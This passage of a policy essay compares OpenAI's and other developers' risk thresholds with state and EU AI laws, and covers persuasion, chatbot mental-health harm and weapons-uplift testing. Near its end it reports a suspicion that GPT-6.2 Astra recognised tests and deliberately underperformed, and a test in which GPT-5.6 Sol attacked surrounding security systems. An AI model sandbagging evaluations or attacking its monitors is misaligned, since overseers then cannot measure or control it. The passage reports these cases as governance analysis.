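The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed case against the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought only the "instantaneous or irremediable" test could explain it, and he accepted the purpose of that test, since there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he objected that persuasion can take away the wish to deal with it. People persuaded by a model may not want to switch it off, and may try to stop anyone else from doing so. He also thought that a company should track a danger long before it arrives, and that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level, however it responded.

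Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for a model far more persuasive than any human, which may never exist. But a weaker form of it applies to lonely users. Those who believe that only the chatbot understands them are unlikely to report it, and they may resent any attempt to make it less agreeable. OpenAI could still change the model without their consent, so the harm isn't impossible to fix in the way Mowshowitz fears. But OpenAI may well take longer to notice the harm, because the users best placed to see it are reluctant to report it.

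### Its return as "harmful manipulation"

A year later, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, under the name "harmful manipulation". It is one of four kinds of risk in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

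For three of its four risks (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control), OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. For the fourth, manipulation, it gives no tiers. It says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess this risk, calls its approach "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is back on a list of risks, but OpenAI still sets no level of it at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

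OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable for influence operations. One flattering post about a politician looks harmless, and the danger becomes visible only when someone sees 5,000 accounts posting versions of it. Testing the model before release can't reveal that pattern. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the lonely user, because the harm to him happens in his own conversations. A tester could write similar conversations and see how the model responds before it is released.

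The definition might not cover his case anyway. Encouraging someone to depend on a chatbot could count as distorting their behavior, but the word "strategic" suggests a plan, and OpenAI's examples are all political. His case would also have to count as a systemic risk, and OpenAI describes those largely in terms of losses from a single incident.

The Model Spec covers a wider range of harms than the thresholds do. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized it on October 29, 2026, around five values that include human agency and care, and said that models should help users make their own decisions. A chatbot that followed those rules would be much less likely to reinforce a user's delusion. However, OpenAI also said that its models don't yet fully reflect the updated rules. A company can release a model that falls short of a published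 aim like this more easily than one that fails to meet a threshold's requirements.

### Can a developer measure persuasion before release?

One defence of OpenAI's decision is that persuasion is too hard to test in advance. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI made this argument to Goldman and Kahn. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service, because that risk is less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

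However, studies had already measured some of chatbots' persuasive effects and found them highly persuasive, as Goldman and Kahn note. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A developer could run a similar experiment with volunteers before a launch and compare the model with human persuaders, as OpenAI's 2023 thresholds did.

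But OpenAI's test for measurability requires a reliable score that also tracks the potential for severe harm. Stealing an election would take much more than changing someone's mind about a conspiracy theory, so an experiment of this kind can measure persuasive ability without establishing how much of it would be catastrophic.

Persuasion is dual-use: talking people out of a conspiracy theory may do them good, so a high score isn't always bad. But knowledge of virology is also dual-use, and OpenAI has a threshold for that. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies played down particular risks just as their models were "inching up" on them.

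### What other developers cover

Developers' frameworks resemble one another partly because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its five tests, and that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz, Meta first proposed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. In 2025, he regretted that OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category, especially because the other laboratories' frameworks didn't have one.

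Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new version still concentrates on catastrophic risks. Its thresholds concern abilities such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons and automating AI research. As with OpenAI, the policy's focus doesn't mean that the company ignores distressed users.

Google DeepMind has gone further on manipulation, adding a threshold for it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold describes a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Its adoption by a major developer counts against the view that manipulation is too vague for a written threshold. But DeepMind's threshold wouldn't cover the lonely user either, because it requires both misuse and harm on a severe scale, and nobody is misusing the model in his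 case.

### The unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds and mostly dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability had shown that a model could be dangerous long before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and brings monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It doesn't mention expanding the thresholds to cover harms to users.

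In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still applying that version when it concluded that Astra had reached that level, although it had strengthened many of its safeguards by then. The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

OpenAI has published parts of its new approach elsewhere. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wants such documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee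 use and another before public release.

These changes mostly make OpenAI review its models earlier, during training, and do little to extend the range of harms it checks for. The company's next proposal also concerned control over AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. They suggested that the first threshold prioritize monitorability, meaning how well people can track what a model is doing, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A chatbot could be easy to monitor in this sense and still harm a user's mental health, for example by telling a lonely man that his neighbours are sending him messages.

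## What do laws require a developer to assess before release?

American law divides harms much as developers' written thresholds do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to assess whether a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. Other laws address chatbots that harm their users, mostly by imposing duties that apply while the product is running. European law is broader. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to consider public mental health before release, though it may conclude that the risk doesn't qualify for a full assessment. None of these laws requires a government to approve a model's safety before launch.

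### California's definition of a catastrophe

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

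- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list excludes some very large harms. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan a shooting that kills 60 people. The death toll exceeds California's threshold, but a gun isn't one of the listed weapons, and the man does the killing rather than the model. The definition also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a criminal directs at every step, because its cyberattack clause covers only a model acting without meaningful oversight. OpenAI's own cybersecurity threshold doesn't require the model to act without oversight.

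The lonely user's case meets neither requirement. It would involve only one death, and a conversation that reinforces a delusion isn't on the list. A lawyer might argue that urging someone to kill himself, as a chatbot might, would be murder if a person did it, but California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

### What SB 53 requires, and what it can stop

California requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it chooses safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so a company with a very lax threshold could comply by publishing it and following it.

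SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not block a release. If a company released a model that its framework required it to withhold, the attorney general could sue. The act therefore goes beyond transparency by turning some of the voluntary commitments in developers' frameworks into legal duties.

But the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in this class. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On its face, that allows a company to loosen a threshold and release a model before the public sees the change.

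Whether or not they plan a release, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries about a problem like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single death can qualify if it results from a loss of control over the model or from theft of its weights. A user's suicide would rarely qualify, because a chatbot that flatters people is usually still under its developer's control.

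### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state then replaced that text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version also leaves out third-party audits and has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

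The replacement text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and requires the same kinds of framework and launch report. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The state office that receives it can ask for more information, but nothing in the text lets the office reject a filing because a model looks dangerous. The fine specific to failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

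Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as its main addition to the earlier states' laws. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

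The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor, who may read unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

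Such an audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a company whose rules are too weak could still pass. It could be useful anyway, because auditors can compare what a developer published with what its staff did. They must also assess its internal controls, including whether senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. At OpenAI, that might show something about how the company makes release decisions in practice. But the audit covers the duties on catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't have to examine how the company weighs users' mental health.

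Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the states share a definition of catastrophe but differ on deadlines, fines and audits. None of the three states can refuse a release on safety grounds.

### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

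The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply. According to European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs it must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
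- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation closely follows the Code's, so the lonely user's case probably falls outside both.

According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A company lists risks that its model might pose to public health, fundamental rights and the other interests in the Act's definition. The Code gives examples, including privacy, discrimination, radicalising content and "public mental health". The company then considers what causes each risk and how it could spread, and decides which risks are systemic.

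If a risk qualifies, the company must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable, which would make it easier to write rules about risks such as emotional reliance.

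The developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and may release the model only if it decides they are. Otherwise, the Code requires it to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text. The developer must explain its judgement to the EU's AI Office, usually by the time the model goes on sale.

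The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, but the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers are stronger than any in the three American laws on catastrophic risk, but they are mainly useful after a model has reached the market.

### Can harm to users' mental health be a systemic risk?

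The Code allows a company to treat harm to chatbot users' mental health as a systemic risk but doesn't require it to. The company must consider public mental health when it lists possible risks, but a risk counts only if it passes every test in the legal definition. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the risk could plausibly pass the tests for market impact and scale. It is less clear whether the harm is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

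One could argue that the risk of a chatbot agreeing with a deluded user is not specific to frontier models, because a fairly simple chatbot can do it too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter favored a narrow reading of the law in general. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they urged the Commission to clarify that these duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

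However, a more capable model may be better at remembering a user's life, keeping up a long conversation and finding arguments that appeal to the user. The Code lists a model's ability to persuade or deceive and its number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also directs signatories to settle doubts about its list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm.

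Whether the harm fits the legal definition may depend on its cause, even if the cause makes little difference to the user. If a new model reinforced delusions more often because it was more persuasive, the risk would be closely tied to its advanced capabilities. If it did so only because the developer had trained it to please people, an older model could have the same fault, and the harm would fit the definition less well.

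No signatory seems to have publicly classed users' mental health as a systemic risk in its own right. OpenAI signed the Code, but its Frontier Governance Framework lists only the four kinds of risk that the Code specifies. A company could have reached a different conclusion in its full report to the AI Office, which it doesn't have to publish. That report must describe how the company looked for risks to public health and the other protected interests, so the AI Office can at least check whether the company considered mental health.

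The Code is much clearer about what a company must report after release. If a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to even one death, the company must report it to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of that involvement. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, it has 15 days. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the death or harm is enough to require a report. A suicide could therefore require a report in Europe, though it would rarely meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.

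Reports of serious incidents can affect later releases, because signatories must consider information about such incidents when they identify risks. A developer that had dismissed mental health as a systemic risk would find that decision harder to defend after reporting 20 suicides. But these reports come only after people have been hurt, and only if the company learns about the deaths.

### Rules for chatbots that harm their users

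California's main law on user harm is SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that only handle tasks such as customer service. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion, but many people use it as one, so the law may well cover it.

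Before letting a companion chatbot talk to users, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

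SB 243 formally makes the protocol a condition of launch, since the operator must have it before anyone can use the chatbot. The law is therefore an exception to the idea that user-harm laws apply only after release. But it sets no test that the model must pass and no maximum failure rate. And if the lonely user never mentions suicide, a chatbot could feed his delusion for months without triggering the required referral.

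A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users for help and regularly remind them that they aren't talking to a person. Utah's 2025 law goes further on testing, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. It gives their suppliers a defence against some legal claims if they follow a written policy that includes testing before release that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than a licensed therapist would. The law doesn't make this testing compulsory, but it shows that lawmakers can write a pre-release standard for mental-health harm.

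In 2025 California's legislature passed a much stricter rule, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these products. A standard of no foreseeable harm may indeed be impossible to meet, because almost any chatbot could foreseeably say something harmful in some conversation.

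### What regulators and Congress have asked for

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects, especially on children, before and after deployment. The orders didn't require them to run any particular test. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though it can use what it learns in later cases.

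State attorneys general have been more demanding. In August 2025, after reports of chatbots having sexualised conversations with minors, 44 of them warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for knowingly harming children. That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, which closely describes the lonely user's problem. They asked for safety tests before release and for independent audits, and warned that harmful outputs might already break state laws.

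Their December letter comes closer than any of these American laws to making release depend on whether a model encourages delusion or dependence in users. But a company could reject the letter's requests unless a court found that existing law required the same thing. California's and Delaware's separate agreements with OpenAI are binding, but they leave the decision to stop a launch to the company's own committee.

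In Congress, proposals on minors and chatbots have ranged from disclosure to bans. The Senate's GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to design or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide. Because that offense covers design, a developer would have a strong reason to test whether its chatbot encourages suicide before launch. The House's SAFE BOTS Act is milder and would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI and to suggest a break after three hours. Neither bill would do much to protect adults with delusions.

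### Liability after the harm

People injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue the operator for damages. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits under older law. A court in such a case may ask whether the company took reasonable care, which can include testing for the problem before release. Liability can therefore encourage companies to run tests that no statute requires.

New York's and Illinois's laws on catastrophic risk give victims no new right to sue, though they leave other legal duties in place. Those duties are nearly all the American law that applies to a shooting a chatbot helped to plan, because the shooting fits neither the states' definition of catastrophe nor the rules on companion chatbots. Liability is least useful for a pandemic, since no company could compensate a million victims. That is a good reason for the law to require more before launch for catastrophic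 harms, but it doesn't explain why the law requires so little testing for smaller-scale harms.

| Instrument | Harms covered | Numerical trigger | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophes involving listed weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Assessment and publication by launch; incident reports at any stage |
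| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a company filing before deployment; from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Company filing from 2027; framework and yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Four specified risks, plus others the developer identifies | None for systemic risk; one death for an incident report | Before launch and throughout the model's use |
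| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors | None | Protocol before use; most duties during operation; lawsuits afterwards |
| New York companion law | Suicide and self-harm; mistaking AI for a person | None | During operation |
| Utah mental-health chatbot law | Harm from chatbots that offer something like therapy | None, but no riskier than a licensed therapist | Optional testing before and after launch, as a legal defence |
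| FTC inquiry | Harm from companion chatbots, especially to children | None | Asks about testing before and after launch |
| Attorneys general's letters | Harm to children; sycophantic and delusional outputs | None | Request tests before launch; warn of liability afterwards |
| GUARD Act (bill, as introduced) | Companions for minors; encouragement of suicide | Users under 18 for the ban | Design, launch and operation |

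## How is help toward weapons of mass destruction measured and turned into a threshold?

State laws require large developers to publish thresholds for catastrophic capabilities but let each developer choose where to set them. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Developers infer uplift from safer tests because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a weapon. When the results leave enough doubt, developers act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

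### Help compared with what?

Suppose 100 people with some laboratory training attempt a harmless but difficult procedure. Five finish it with a search engine and 15 with a new model, so the model triples the success rate. Now suppose the comparison group uses last year's chatbot instead of a search engine, and 13 finish. The new model seems to add almost nothing, although it helps people as much as before.

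OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might dismiss ten successive 10% increases as small, though together they would make the last model about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting point.

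OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses search engines as the comparison for its lowest tier, which covers models that give little advantage over public information or only minor help to experts. OpenAI describes the next tier as giving a novice something close to direct contact with a specialist, including accurate troubleshooting. A search engine can't work out which step went wrong in a particular person's failed experiment.

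The 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce, because researchers can take chatbots away from a comparison group but can't give it the internet of 2021. It also doesn't measure how much a company's own release would change the danger. If a rival already offers the same help, the new model may show large uplift over 2021 and still add little danger.

### The thresholds for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

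OpenAI attaches specific requirements to its High and Critical thresholds in each area.

| OpenAI's threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Tighten security, and add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or make a threat from start to finish without a person when connected to equipment | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
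| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | The same as for High biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The same as for Critical biology |

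In biology, OpenAI's High threshold mainly concerns how many people could carry out an attack, and its Critical threshold how severe the attack could be. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both kinds of weapon. A model that is unusually capable in chemistry might therefore get too low a rating.

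Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. A model at CB-2 can help better-resourced groups make new kinds that could do far more damage. For CB-1, Anthropic relies on real-time filters that block dangerous exchanges and on tighter security for the model's weights. CB-2 calls for stronger protections because a well-funded team with experts can get around obstacles that would stop a beginner.

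OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful" help, so it isn't clear whether a model that made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed would cross the High threshold.

### From automated tests to judgement

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its Preparedness Framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information, troubleshoot laboratory work, and use tools, for example to order materials online.

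These tests are quick enough to repeat for every release, but they measure what the model knows and does, not whether a person succeeds with its help. Web access makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a model that can browse may look up an answer instead of working it out, so its score may overstate its reasoning ability. The answer may still be useful to an attacker, but it provides uplift only if the attacker couldn't easily have found the same page.

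If the automated scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a closer investigation. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, and outside organisations may run their own tests. Experts can spot answers that sound right but would fail in practice, but they can also fill in missing steps without noticing, so they may overestimate how much an answer would help a novice.

Experts don't always agree, either. In November 2026, OpenAI rated its new GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's report, describes conflicting results. Since GPT-6 Astra, scores had fallen slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and risen slightly on its tests for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found some gains and losses, and two leading experts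 thought the new Astra was weak overall at thinking up threats.

The advisory group weighs all this evidence, including how sound each test was, and recommends a level without using a formula. OpenAI kept the rating at High but said it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

A human trial measures uplift most directly, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

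If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four and five people. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial was also too small to detect even a large effect on this outcome. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The researchers later pooled the results of separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate included both no benefit and a doubling.

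Small gains on each step could matter a great deal to someone who has to complete all of them. If a procedure had five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, about 3% of people would finish. If a model raised the chance to 60% at each step, about 8% would. The trial's main result shows no sign of gains compounding like this, but too few people finished in either group to rule it out.

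The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten failed with or without AI. It should make people cautious about inferring real-world danger from a model's high score on written questions. But it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable and whose users have had another year to learn to work with them. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public. Because the trial tested beginners, it is relevant to the High and CB-1 thresholds but hardly at all to what a model could do for an expert.

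### When a developer can't rule out a threshold

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the High safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

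The company's later Frontier Governance Framework describes this practice in general terms. When the company was "unable to rule out" that a model had reached a new threshold, it treated the model as having done so, even without direct evidence.

A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably can't guide a novice through it, so a low score can help show that the model is below a threshold. A high score shows only that the model has some of the abilities it would need. Once models do well on every available test, the tests can no longer help show that they are below the threshold, but the high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous.

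The consequences of the two possible errors also favor caution. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, some biologists are refused help they should get, but the company can relax the safeguards later. If it wrongly clears a model, someone may use it in an attack that nobody can undo. The Hong trial suggests that the 2025 precaution may have been unnecessary, but its results are also compatible with a substantial increase in risk.

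The rule leaves a developer a lot of discretion, though. Nobody can completely rule anything out, so the developer has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger it, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure for that either.

The rule also fails if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because it could then appear safely below a threshold. Mowshowitz suspects something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. He thinks this would best explain the conflicting biology results. His evidence is indirect, and a model can also simply be bad at a task. He doubts the GPT-6.2 models belong at the Critical level but isn't confident that they don't. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tells testers either to overcome such underperformance or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

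### How doubt about Astra became a Critical rating

When OpenAI applied the rule at a higher level, to GPT-6 Astra, it disrupted the company's own research. The company based its "cannot rule out" announcement of August 7 on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

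When an alert from OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

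Within 25 days, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding that Astra was Critical. It settled the question sooner than in biology partly because cyberattacks are much easier to test. Testers can give a model an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in. They don't need a comparison group of novices, because the Critical threshold concerns what the model can do without human guidance.

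A model that can attack systems by itself is dangerous even if nobody asks it to attack. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, in a simulated setting, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a correction to Astra's system card six days after launch, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

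Because of the rating, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to vetted users instead of cancelling the release. It acknowledged that the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing their own security weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

It is debatable whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let other work continue. The new controls were arguably the missing standard, but OpenAI was writing them while it developed the model they applied to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 framework, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response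 to Critical capabilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

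A sensible argument for this is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals will stop few attackers but will still obstruct vaccine researchers.

The objection is that the clause rewards developers for racing to release models. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to launch quickly, and noted that OpenAI already faced accusations of lowering its standards. If every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk, because the others had already lowered their safeguards.

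The conditions are meant to prevent this, and the duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival does stop OpenAI from matching the worst company. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions. The risk assessment would be especially difficult because a second unguarded model may add to the risk from the first. ChatGPT reaches far more people than most rivals, and an attacker could use one model to check another's answers for mistakes.

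The clause also brings back the moving comparison that the 2021 baseline avoids, because a rival's release can change how much protection a High model gets, though not whether OpenAI's model counts as High. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause by early December 2026. However, under a separate instruction in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough, and that instruction doesn't require telling the public.

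## How much mental-health harm do chatbots cause?

Nobody knows how much mental-health harm chatbots cause. Trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use neither helps nor harms the average person's mental health much. But doctors, families and users have described people who became deluded or suicidal during long conversations with a chatbot. Those accounts deserve investigation, though we can't tell from them how often the chatbot was to blame.

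Many of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots are suffering, but it is hard to tell how much of that suffering the chatbots caused.

People often confuse three quantities: how many users show signs of distress, how often the chatbot responds badly, and how often it makes a user's mental health worse. If a million users mentioned suicide and the chatbot persuaded them all to get help, distress would be common but the chatbot would have done no harm.

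### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

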